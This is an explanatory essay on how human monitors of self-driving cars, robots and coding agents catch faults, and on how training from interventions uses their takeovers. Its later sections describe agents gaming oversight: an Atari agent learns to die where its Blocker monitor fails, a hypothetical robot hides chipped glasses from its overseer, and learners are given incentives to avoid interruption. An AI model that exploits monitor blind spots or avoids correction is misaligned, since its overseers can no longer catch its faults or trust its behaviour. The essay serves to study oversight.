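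Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, treat the reports as an example of a wider mistake, using monitoring data as if it came from a designed comparison. They point out that an accurate count of events can still fail to measure safety if the link between the two is only assumed. With disengagements, that link depends on the driver's hit rate, which nobody published.

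### What companies report under the 2026 rules

On 28 April 2026, California adopted rules that replace disengagement reports with several other kinds of data (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons that indicate little about safety. The department accepted the companies' argument for this change.

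When a test driver is in the car, companies must now report takeovers made in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. For cars without a driver, they must report each time a vehicle becomes immobilised. They must also report miles travelled, crashes and hard braking. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Police can issue notices when a car breaks traffic law, and the company must pass these on. Manufacturers must begin the new monthly reports on failures, immobilisations, miles and braking within 120 days of the rules taking effect.

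The definition of a system failure should remove most courtesy and precautionary takeovers, which brings f close to zero. It doesn't change h, because if a car fails and the driver doesn't notice, there is no takeover and nothing to report. The company still has to judge whether a takeover was a response to a failure, and it may be tempted to decide that the driver was being careful. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* has fields for the time, place and causes of each failure but, unlike the old reports, not for who started the takeover.

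Hard braking and police notices are more useful here because neither depends on the test driver noticing anything. They still cover only some faults. If Koopman's car ran a red light on an empty street, it wouldn't brake, and there might be no police officer nearby to see it.

### Help from a distance

After a company removes the driver, people may still help the car from an office. California's rules distinguish a remote driver, who can steer the vehicle, from a remote assistant, who gives the vehicle guidance while it keeps control. Remote drivers need a permit, but the DMV dropped a proposal to require one for each assistant, on the grounds that assistants don't drive.

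Suppose a self-driving car stops behind a parked lorry because its software can't determine whether to cross the centre line. An assistant looks through the car's cameras and tells it to go round. The passenger notices a short pause and someone on the pavement sees a car driving itself, but a person made the difficult decision. Whether this counts as an intervention depends on who started it. It does if the assistant spotted a bad plan and corrected it, but it is closer to approval if the car stopped and requested help.

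Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars on 4brad, explains that in a car without a safety driver, only a remote order to stop or a software failure would count as a disengagement. Cruise reported no disengagements in its first 6,400 miles without a driver. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that staff were assisting Cruise's cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. The two figures come from different years and conditions, so they aren't a fair comparison, but they show how much human help a count of disengagements can leave out.

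The new rules close part of this gap by requiring a car that gets stuck to be recorded as an immobilisation, but they may not capture a car that slows down, gets advice and drives on. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, also wanted regular data on how often emergency workers reach a remote assistant within the 30 seconds that state law allows. It complained that the draft rules relied on companies to certify this themselves.

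A company could replace ten takeovers with forty requests for remote help and truthfully report that its disengagement rate had fallen to zero. An outsider judging how much a driverless fleet depends on people would therefore need to know how often remote assistants help, how long each session lasts, and what would have happened without the help.

### What a monitor signals without stepping in

Because the absence of an intervention is hard to interpret, another sign of what the monitor noticed would help. Researchers have looked for one in people's eyes, how long they hesitate, and their brain activity.

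Eye tracking shows whether someone had a chance to see a fault, but not whether they understood it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable self-driving system on a closed track for about half an hour, until the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the way. Twenty-one of them crashed into the obstacle while looking at it. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them, but neither measure prevented these crashes. Many of the drivers seem to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

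Gaze data are more informative when someone doesn't look at a display than when they do. A monitor who never looked at a gauge can't have caught a fault that showed only there, so eye tracking sets an upper limit on the share of faults caught. In the track experiment that limit would have been close to 100%, well above the share of drivers who avoided the obstacle.

How long a person hesitates can indicate how close a decision was. In *Revealed Strength of Preference* (2019), Konovalov and Krajbich show that people tend to take longer to choose when they are nearly indifferent, and that response times can help predict whether they would reverse the choice if asked again. This could be useful where an AI agent needs approval, because every click is timed. A person who approves after a long pause may have nearly refused. When a person only monitors the agent, there is usually no response to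 time, so someone who almost pressed the stop button leaves the same record as someone who never considered it. A designer would have to record something else, such as a hand moving towards the button.

The California data do include one kind of delay, the time test drivers took to take over after the car alerted them. Dixit and colleagues found that it averaged 0.83 seconds and grew as the cars covered more miles. They read the increase as growing trust, but it could also be reduced alertness. Because the time is measured from the alert, it doesn't show how long drivers took to notice a fault by themselves.

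Brain activity is a more direct sign of detection. When people see an error, scalp electrodes pick up a characteristic voltage change, called an error-related potential, within about half a second. In *Human or not human?*, Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2019) recorded brain activity while people supervised either another person or a machine. They found broadly similar responses to the errors of both, so the response doesn't seem to depend on watching a human fail. But that result comes from averaging over many errors, and a useful signal from the person monitoring has to work on one error at a time.

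Single errors are much harder to recognise. In *Learning from EEG Error-Related Potentials in Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2010), Chavarriaga and Millán had people watch a cursor that sometimes moved away from its target. A program given only their brain activity identified 75.8% of the wrong moves and 63.2% of the correct ones. Zhang and colleagues (2015) showed drivers an arrow before each junction, which did not always match the way they meant to turn. A program used the drivers' brain activity to classify the arrow as right or wrong, with an accuracy of about 70% in a simulator and 68% in a real car.

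These accuracies are too low to settle the question in the first table. At Chavarriaga and Millán's rates, the program would flag about 370 of every 1,000 actions if five were faults, and about 374 if fifteen were. Even if both rates were known exactly and never changed, it would take about 61,000 actions to separate the two cases by two standard deviations. The program could still help teach a simple machine, as Chavarriaga and Millán intended, because a machine that makes the same choice many times can average out the program's mistakes.

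Some researchers have used these signals to correct robots as they work. In *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals* (2018), DelPreto and colleagues had people watch a robot choose one of three targets for a drill. With a person supervising, the robot's accuracy rose from 70% to over 97%. Brain activity could stop the robot, but the person then showed it the right target with a hand gesture. The gesture is an ordinary deliberate intervention, so we can't tell from this result how well the robot would have done with brain signals alone.

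The signals also appear to weaken when people stop paying attention. In *Mind Wandering and Motor Control*, Kam and colleagues (2012) asked people to estimate a length of time, told them how well they had done, and occasionally asked whether their mind had been on the task. The brain's response to the feedback was smaller just before people reported that their mind had wandered. The feedback was about their own performance rather than a machine's, so this is indirect evidence about monitors. It suggests that fewer error signals from a monitor's brain could mean fewer faults or less attention, the same ambiguity as before. However, rare faults may produce stronger signals, since the brain usually responds more strongly to unexpected events. Researchers would have to measure these signals during a long quiet shift to learn which effect is larger.

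### Telling fewer faults from fewer detections

Three measurements would be more useful than any of these signals. The simplest is the number of actions or miles over which the faults could have occurred, in comparable conditions. Without it, even a count of crashes is hard to use. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that American companies must report crashes nationally but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

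Driverless miles are better for this purpose because no safety driver's attention can affect the number of crashes. Lin and colleagues describe a Waymo analysis of 7.14 million such miles, which compared the company's crashes with those of human drivers. They add that severe crashes are so rare that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show a difference in them. Crash counts are also of little use for judging a process that still has a monitor, since a good monitor prevents crashes.

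To estimate how many faults a monitor misses, somebody independent has to review actions on which the monitor did nothing. In the first table, a reviewer who checks 1,000 of these at random should find an average of about 0.5 missed faults if the monitor catches 90%, and ten or eleven if it catches 30%, which is an easy difference to see. If the reviewer finds none, the rate of missed faults is probably below 3 in 1,000. Rarer faults require larger samples, so showing that the rate is below 3 in 100,000 means checking 100,000 actions and finding none. The reviewer also needs better information than the monitor had, such as the eventual outcome, or they will overlook the same faults.

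The remaining measurement is the share of known faults that the monitor catches. If an experimenter presents 50 known faults and the monitor stops 15, the hit rate is about 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 44%. Dividing the 4.5 genuine interventions by that rate gives an estimate of 15 faults per 1,000 actions, with a range from 10 to 24. If the monitor had stopped 45 of the 50, the estimate would be 5, with a range from 4.7 to 5.7. A fairly small test is therefore enough to distinguish the two explanations, provided someone has already removed the false alarms from the intervention count, as Google tried to do with its simulator. None of California's new reporting categories gives the department this hit rate for safety drivers.

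If the known faults are easier to see than the natural ones, the monitor will catch a larger share of them, and the estimate of the total will be too low. The review of unflagged actions can reveal this error. If the test gives an estimate of 5 faults per 1,000 actions, but the reviewer finds 10 per 1,000 that the monitor missed, then the known faults were too easy to see.

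## How does a policy learn from interventions as they become rare?

When interventions are also training data, a monitor's misses affect what the policy learns. In HG-DAgger, the method used on the test car, each new version of the policy learns from the expert's takeovers in earlier rounds. If the expert overlooks a fault, nothing in the new data corrects it. Successful training also makes takeovers rarer, so later versions have fewer new corrections to learn from. Some researchers plan for this decline. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) includes a diagram in which human interaction decreases as the policy develops.

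### Copying and weighting corrections

HG-DAgger treats each takeover as a demonstration to copy and adds it to the data from earlier rounds. Kelly and colleagues started with 10,000 recorded steps of expert driving, then ran five rounds that were meant to add 2,000 steps each. The last round added fewer, because the policy was already avoiding danger without help.

In a short test on the real car, the resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road. A policy trained with DAgger's random switching had one collision and left the road once. A policy trained only on uninterrupted expert driving also had one collision, but left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this is too little data for a firm comparison.

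HG-DAgger discards whatever the policy did by itself. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, keep most of it in a system called Sirius. They treat a takeover as a sign that the person has stopped trusting the robot, and use its timing to decide how much each recorded action should count. The policy learns to copy the recorded actions, each with this weight:

weight = share wanted in training / share in the recorded data

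Steps where the operator has taken over get half of the total weight. The 15 robot actions before each takeover get none, because the operator took about two seconds to react and the robot was probably already going wrong during that time. The initial demonstrations keep their original share of the data, and the robot's other actions get the remaining weight. The shares in the table are invented.

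| | Share of recorded data | Share wanted | Weight of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Steps under human control | 15% | 50% | 3.3 |
| Robot actions just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |

If people controlled only 2% of the steps in the data, each of those steps would have a weight of 25, so one clumsy step of correction would count as much as 25 steps of demonstration. This matters because Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections were generally worse than their demonstrations.

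Liu and colleagues limited this problem by running each round until the new steps under human control reached a third of the number of demonstration steps. This kept the number of corrections per round constant, but the robot had to run for longer to collect them. Over three rounds on four tasks, the share of steps under human control fell. Liu and colleagues report that their policies' success rates beat those of the best existing methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. Each task had only one operator, so a change in that person's habits could explain part of the fall in interventions.

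Sirius treats the absence of an intervention as evidence that the action was good. A fault that the operator misses stays in the data with a weight of 0.5, and the next policy learns to copy it. The 15-action window causes a similar problem. If the operator needs five seconds to notice a subtle fault, its first three seconds count as good behaviour.

The robot's uninterrupted attempts may not be very useful. When Liu and colleagues limited the memory to 500 attempts and deleted those with the fewest interventions first, the robot performed at least as well as when they kept every attempt, which for one task meant over 3,000. This suggests that a designer who worries about silent approval could discard many of these attempts with little loss in performance.

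Korkmaz and Bıyık take the opposite view and try to learn more from the times when the person doesn't intervene. Their method trains one network to predict what the person thinks the robot will do, and another to act as the person would. The second network becomes the robot's new policy. If the person doesn't intervene where the model predicted they would, training brings the two networks closer together, so the new policy moves towards what the robot was already doing. This is useful if the robot was right, but harmful if the person didn't intervene because they were looking elsewhere.

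In four simulated tasks, the method matched or beat every alternative after 15 attempts at each task. But the simulated people intervened the way the method assumes people do, so a lack of intervention was more informative than it would be with a real person who gets distracted.

### Takeovers as penalties and bonuses

RLIF uses only the timing of takeovers. As Korkmaz and Bıyık describe it, the policy receives a negative reward when a person takes over and zero the rest of the time. Suppose the penalty is −1 and each step of delay shrinks it by 1%. An action that leads to a takeover ten steps later is then worth −0.90, and one that leads to a takeover a hundred steps later is worth −0.37. The policy therefore learns to delay or avoid takeovers.

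This lets RLIF learn from people who know when something is wrong but can't fix it well. However, each takeover provides very little information. If someone steers for forty steps, HG-DAgger gets forty examples, while RLIF gets one penalty. Once takeovers stop, every action earns a reward of zero, so the reward doesn't distinguish good actions from ones the monitor tolerated or missed.

Korkmaz and Bıyık found RLIF unreliable in most of their tasks, possibly because it had too little data. In tests with real people, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that RLIF failed to learn in the time allowed. Each group was comparing it with its own method, so these results may not show RLIF at its best.

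Teegavarapu and colleagues propose Q-OIL, a method that rewards the policy for doing what the person did. The robot earns its usual reward for completing the task, plus a small bonus for each step under human control. The bonus encourages the policy to explore actions like the person's without requiring it to copy them exactly.

A simple version of this idea would teach the robot to make mistakes. Suppose completing the task earns 1, each step under human control earns a bonus of 0.1, and a takeover lasts ten steps. With the same 1% discount per step, an action that provokes a takeover gains about 0.95 from later bonuses, almost as much as the reward for completing the task.

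Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by training two critics, which are networks that estimate the value of an action. One learns only from the task reward. The other includes the bonus for the current step but takes its estimate of everything afterwards from the first:

Q_bonus(x, a) = task reward + bonus + γ × Q_task(next situation)

γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in the example. The action that triggers a takeover gets no bonus, and the first critic's estimate of what follows doesn't include any. When the researchers removed this separation, performance got worse as they increased the bonus.

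The influence of the bonus fades as takeovers become rarer, because training draws evenly from all recorded steps. If 4,000 of the first 20,000 steps were under human control and none of the next 80,000 were, the share with a bonus drops from 20% to 4%. The policy then learns mostly from the task reward, which can correct a fault that the monitor missed only if the fault affects the reward. For example, a reward for putting a pen in a bowl doesn't discourage the robot from scratching the bowl.

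In the researchers' comparisons on real robots, with one person supervising, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10–50% higher than other methods with almost 30% less human effort. They also used it to improve a pretrained robot model on two tasks that need two arms. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 attempts, while the best rival method never succeeded. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of ten attempts, against 30% for the rival, but with so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

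The four methods use the same takeover differently, and they also disagree about what silence means.

| | Steps under human control | Steps just before a takeover | All other robot steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies them | Ignores them | Ignores them |
| Sirius | Copies them with extra weight | Ignores the last 15 | Copies them with less weight |
| RLIF | No reward | Lose value because a penalty follows | No reward |
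| Q-OIL | Task reward plus a bonus | Task reward only | Task reward only |

HG-DAgger ignores everything the robot does by itself, so it doesn't treat a person's silence as approval. This keeps missed faults from becoming examples to copy, but it doesn't correct them.

### How much watching each correction takes

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) worked out how much human time this kind of training needs. Two of the researchers watched AI agents learn slowed-down Atari games and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe, as they had defined it. In Pong, for example, they kept the agent's paddle out of a zone at the bottom of the screen. A safe action replaced each blocked one, and the agent received a penalty. After about four hours, the researchers trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate their decisions and take over the monitoring.

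The time they needed follows from a simple formula:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation. One observation in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 such examples. Collecting them took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. After the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent like that, collecting 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 111 days. The extra time would have been spent waiting for examples, because the Blocker's task would have been no harder to learn.

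Saunders and colleagues point out that a faster-learning agent can therefore make the human's job longer. They suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while someone is there to block them. They also suggest letting the person take a break when the agent is nowhere near danger, but a program would then have to recognise new dangers without missing any.

Counting only the time a person spends in control leaves out most of this work. If the share of steps under human control falls from 10% to 1%, the person has to watch ten times as many steps for each step of correction. Liu and colleagues measured workload by the share of steps under human control, but acknowledge that their operator still had to monitor the robot constantly.

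An agent can also lose what it learned about avoiding faults once they become rare. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues removed the Blocker and only penalised the agent for catastrophes. The agent never stopped causing them. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned because its recent training no longer includes relevant examples. The agent avoided catastrophes for so long that it forgot how to avoid them, then had to learn again from another one. Keeping old corrections in the training data, as HG-DAgger does, should reduce this problem.

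### Training removes the faults people can see

The monitor catches some kinds of fault much more often than others, so the remaining corrections come unevenly from the remaining faults. This makes the scarcity of corrections matter more. Suppose a policy has 50 obvious faults, which the monitor catches 90% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which it catches 10% of the time. Each fault appears once per round, and training removes every fault the monitor catches.

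| Round | Obvious faults | Subtle faults | All faults | Interventions | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 45 + 5 = 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 45 | 50 | 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 41 | 0.45 + 4.05 = 4.5 | 11% |

By the third round, interventions have fallen by 91% but faults by only 59%. The monitor is still as good at catching each kind of fault as in the first round, but it catches a smaller share of faults overall because nearly all the ones that are easy to catch have gone.

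If a monitor catches a share h of the F faults of one kind in each round, and training removes the ones it catches, F(1 − h)ⁿ remain after n rounds. Training removes almost all the obvious faults in two rounds but takes about seven to halve the number of subtle ones.

The corrections also come from a narrower set of situations. The first round includes 45 corrections of obvious faults and five of subtle ones. The third round has 40 subtle faults and about four corrections in total. The other 36 or so faults pass without an intervention, and a method that counts silence as approval treats them as good behaviour.

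The example assumes that the monitor raises no false alarms and catches each kind of fault at a constant rate, and that training fixes exactly what the monitor catches and creates no new faults. In practice, a monitor who rarely sees faults will probably catch a smaller share of both kinds, which would make interventions fall even faster. If the policy forgets earlier corrections, obvious faults could return, though they would be easy to catch again as long as someone was still watching.

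The most optimistic change is to let corrections generalise, so that correcting one subtle fault also removes two similar ones. Faults would then go from 100 to 40 to 25, and interventions from 50 to 8 to about 3. The policy would improve much more, but interventions would still fall faster than faults. The two would fall at the same rate only if training removed subtle faults as quickly as obvious ones, for example because both had the same cause.

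No robot study described here measured this effect directly. To measure it, researchers would need to label the faults in each round independently of the monitor and track how visible they were. Success rates provide a partial check, since they rise if the policy is completing more tasks, but they reflect only faults that make the task fail.

### Avoiding takeovers without avoiding faults

In the selection example, training does not correct subtle faults. Penalising takeovers can be worse, because it may favour a policy that makes more faults.

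Suppose a robot can load glasses into a dishwasher in two ways. The slow way never damages a glass, but looks so hesitant that an impatient monitor takes over in 3 of every 100 loads. The fast way chips a glass in 10 of every 100 loads, but always on the side facing away from the monitor, who notices and takes over in only one of those ten. If the robot is penalized 1 per takeover, the average penalty per load is 0.03 for the slow way and 0.01 for the fast way, so it learns the fast way. If it were penalized 1 per chipped glass instead, the average would be 0 for the slow way and 0.10 for the fast way.

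The robot tries different ways of loading, and training reinforces those that lead to fewer takeovers, whether or not the robot can detect that someone is watching. Missed faults and unnecessary takeovers both contribute to the problem, since the monitor in this example overlooks the chips and takes over when the robot loads carefully.

In Road Runner, another of the games that Saunders and colleagues used, the agent learned to exploit its monitor's errors. The researchers wanted it not to die on the first level, but it could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying that level. The Blocker prevented the usual ways of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to stop the fatal action. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes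 correcting labelling mistakes in the Blocker's training data, which reduced the average death rate twentyfold but not to zero.

The monitor in that case was a program, and a person would probably have noticed the agent dying repeatedly in the same corner. The game also gave the agent an incentive to die, which the dishwasher robot doesn't have. The example shows that ordinary trial and error can find what a monitor misses, but not how often this would happen with a human monitor. Training on human approval can also make errors harder for people to see.

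In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed how to keep interruptions from influencing what an agent learns. In one of their examples, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more valuable work of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot and brings it back in. The robot may learn to stay inside because its trips outside often end early.

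To put invented numbers on this, suppose fetching a box is worth 1, sorting inside is worth 0.6, and an interrupted trip is worth nothing. If it rains half the time, trips outside earn 0.5 on average, so the robot does better by staying inside. Whether it learns to do so depends on how it estimates the value of going out:

- Sarsa, a common learning method, uses the action that the robot goes on to take, even if a person forces it to turn back. Its estimate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so it prefers to stay inside.
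- Q-learning uses the best action available once the robot is outside, which is to fetch the box. Its estimate is 1, so it prefers to go out however often people interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, provided the agent still gets enough chances to explore. Sarsa isn't, but a modified version can be.

RLIF needs the opposite property, because it can learn from takeovers only if they affect the policy's estimates. This also gives the policy an incentive to avoid takeovers. With a penalty of 1 per takeover and no task reward, the warehouse robot would score −0.5 for going outside and 0 for staying in, however valuable the boxes were. A designer could have someone review each takeover and penalise only those that followed a real fault. The slow dishwasher robot would then not be penalised for its monitor's impatience, but the fast one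 would still go unpenalised for nine of its ten chipped glasses.

An interruptible learner can still have faults. Ignoring interruptions removes one incentive to avoid the monitor, but the policy is still trained to maximize its task reward. If chipped glasses don't reduce that reward, the policy has no incentive to stop chipping them.

### Letting a program time the intervention

A program could reduce the watching by deciding when the policy needs help. Kelly and colleagues took a step towards this by using several neural networks to drive the car and measuring how much they disagreed. They recorded the disagreement at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to set a threshold. In simulation, the trained policy collided about a twelfth as often per metre when it started below the threshold as when it started above it. But networks trained on the same data can agree on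 a mistake, and a fault that the expert missed has no effect on the threshold.

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) compares the robot's camera images and planned movements with those from the attempts used to train the policy. After two poor matches in a row, the program hands control to a human operator. It keeps checking what the policy would do while the operator works, and hands control back after two good matches in a row.

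They tested this on seven tasks with a two-armed robot, including folding towels and packing boxes. In the comparison condition, an operator decided when to take over and hand back control. The table shows averages after two rounds of training, with 25 unassisted attempts per task.

| | Success rate | Extra human control per task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 30.9% | None |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
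| Takeovers timed by the operator | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| Takeovers timed by the program | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

Tang and Zhi explain that an operator often keeps control after the robot has recovered, so part of the recording shows situations that the policy could already handle rather than the correction. In their set-up, a third of the training examples in each round came from new takeovers. If the recovery took only four seconds of a typical ten-second takeover, about 13% of the training examples would show a recovery, instead of 33%.

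The explanation is plausible, but Tang and Zhi didn't test it separately. On one task, packing a towel into a box, the program's takeovers took more operator time than the manual ones (112 seconds against 83) and still led to a better policy (84% success against 60%). Shorter takeovers can't explain that result. The program's takeovers may also have come at more useful moments. Tang and Zhi could separate the two effects by cutting the unnecessary endings from the manual recordings and retraining the policy.

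They also tested whether the program detected failures. In ten attempts, they moved the box five centimetres so that the robot missed its grasp, and the program called for help every time. It raised no false alarms in ten normal attempts. With so few attempts, the true detection rate for this fault could be as low as about 70%. The program checks for situations and movements unlike those in its memory, so it may miss a fault that resembles a successful attempt.

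A program like this could still help with the subtle faults in the earlier example if it catches some that the person misses. If it caught half of them independently of the person, the two together would catch 55%, compared with 10% for the person alone. A program trained to imitate the person's interventions, as the Blocker was, would probably miss many of the same faults.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also gives a program control over the correction itself. The system chooses between the learned policy, a routine that steers the robot back towards a successful demonstration, and a program that carries out a plan for the task. It learns which choice works best from the task reward, minus a penalty for using help. A person takes over only for safety.

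Across five tasks, the average success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67% for the best alternatives. A person controlled the robot for 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL, a method that relies on human corrections. But the policy had human or automatic help in 56.04% of steps, so counting only human takeovers greatly understates how much help it received.

To find out whether the policy still needs help, the system regularly withholds it for a while and compares the robot's progress with a demonstration. These periods get longer after a run of good results and shorter if the robot strays too far from the demonstrated path. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training. Its success rate in separate tests rose from zero to 88%, so the drop in assistance reflected a real improvement.

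The automatic help still requires human work. For each task, somebody has to prepare the program that carries out task plans. When Lin and colleagues removed this program, the success rate fell to zero on both tasks they tried. The 0.77% doesn't include the preparation or the time of the person standing by to take over in an emergency.

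## How do people monitor AI agents at work?

People who use AI agents at work mostly decide for themselves how to monitor them, whereas researchers made that decision in the robot studies. Users can approve each action before it happens, or let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. The software records both approvals and interruptions, so usage logs show how these habits change across very large numbers of people, though they don't show which of the agent's actions were faults.

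Much of the evidence concerns Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. During the period most of these figures cover, it asked permission for such actions by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. Its main results on monitoring seem to conflict at first.

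| | Whose use | Unit | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-approval | Public users, by experience | Share of sessions | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Interruptions | Public users, by experience | Share of turns | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced) |
| Interventions | Anthropic's staff, August to December 2025 | Number per session | 5.4 | 3.3 |

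A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a session can contain many turns.

Anthropic attributes the results for public users to a change in how they monitor. Beginners tend to approve each action in advance, so they can refuse a bad one at the prompt and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong.

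The switch to auto-approval probably explains only part of the rise in interruptions. As users gained experience, the share of turns under auto-approval went from 20% to 40%. If nothing else changed, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns with auto-approval and only 1% without it for the overall interruption rate to rise from 5% to 9% (0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 5, and 0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 1 = 9). A gap that large is possible, but it seems more likely that experienced users also interrupt more often within the same mode.

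Experienced users could interrupt a larger share of turns simply because they give the agent longer jobs. If the chance of an interruption per action stays the same, making turns about 1.8 times as long is enough to raise the share of interrupted turns from 5% to 9%. The heaviest users may also have been unusual from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

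The staff figures cover a different group of people and use a different unit. A session of 100 short turns with interruptions in 5% of them has five interruptions, while a session of 35 longer turns with interruptions in 9% has about three. Interruptions can therefore become more common per turn but less common per session.

Staff intervened less while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions was probably partly because there were fewer faults, but the study did not count the faults that users missed, so it is unclear how much of the drop this explains.

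### Why people interrupt, and when the agent stops itself

Anthropic used Claude, the model that runs the agent, to sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. The table gives the most common reasons.

| Why people interrupted | Share | Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
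| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

At most about half of the interruptions (32% plus 17%) clearly respond to something wrong with the agent's work. Some of those may not involve a fault, since the user may have forgotten to mention the "missing context". At least 19% have nothing to do with faults. These shares also depend on Claude's interpretation of the conversations, which Anthropic's researchers could not inspect by hand because of privacy rules.

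In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 57% reported watching the output and intervening when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Developers may see fewer such commands, so the lower figure doesn't show that they tolerate them.

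According to Anthropic, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and the gap widens as tasks get harder. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

An agent's questions help only with problems it recognises. An agent that confidently misreads a request will carry on without asking. Good questions also prevent some interruptions, so users may interrupt less often because the agent asks more, even if it is no better at working alone and they watch it as closely as before.

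Anthropic argues that the rise in interruptions among experienced users indicates "some form of active monitoring". This is reasonable, because someone who never looks at the agent can't correct it. But experienced users could interrupt more often without catching a larger share of faults. Suppose a beginner's agent makes a fault in 8 of every 100 turns, and the beginner catches 4 of these faults by interrupting. An experienced user sets harder tasks, so the agent makes a fault in 30 of every 100 turns, and the user catches 8. The experienced user interrupts twice as often but catches 27% of the faults instead of 50%.

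Harder tasks seem to get less human involvement. Among agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones. Anthropic could see only single actions from these agents, so it may have missed people who checked the work later.

### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that they accept 97%. Anthropic concludes that many users approve by reflex.

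The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a user is stopping dangerous actions. If 5 of every 1,000 proposed actions are dangerous, a perfect monitor approves 995 of them. A user who approves 970 may have refused all five dangerous actions along with 25 harmless ones, or refused 30 harmless actions and let every dangerous one through. The rate does limit how many dangerous actions the user can have stopped. If 50 of the 1,000 were dangerous, a user who refused only 30 let at least 20 dangerous ones through.

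The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because the approval rate counts only actions that produce a prompt, and users can choose which ones do. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as evidence that people examine plans more carefully than single actions. That may be true, but a plan also contains more to object to. If users object to 3% of steps, and reject a plan when they object to any of its steps, they will reject 39% of plans with 16 steps (1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 0.39). They could therefore be examining each step of a plan only as carefully as a single action.

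Plans may also be easier to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, links 31 of them to prompts that didn't show what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, users had let the agent act without asking. The analysis includes only cases where damage occurred, so it can show how approval fails but not how often.

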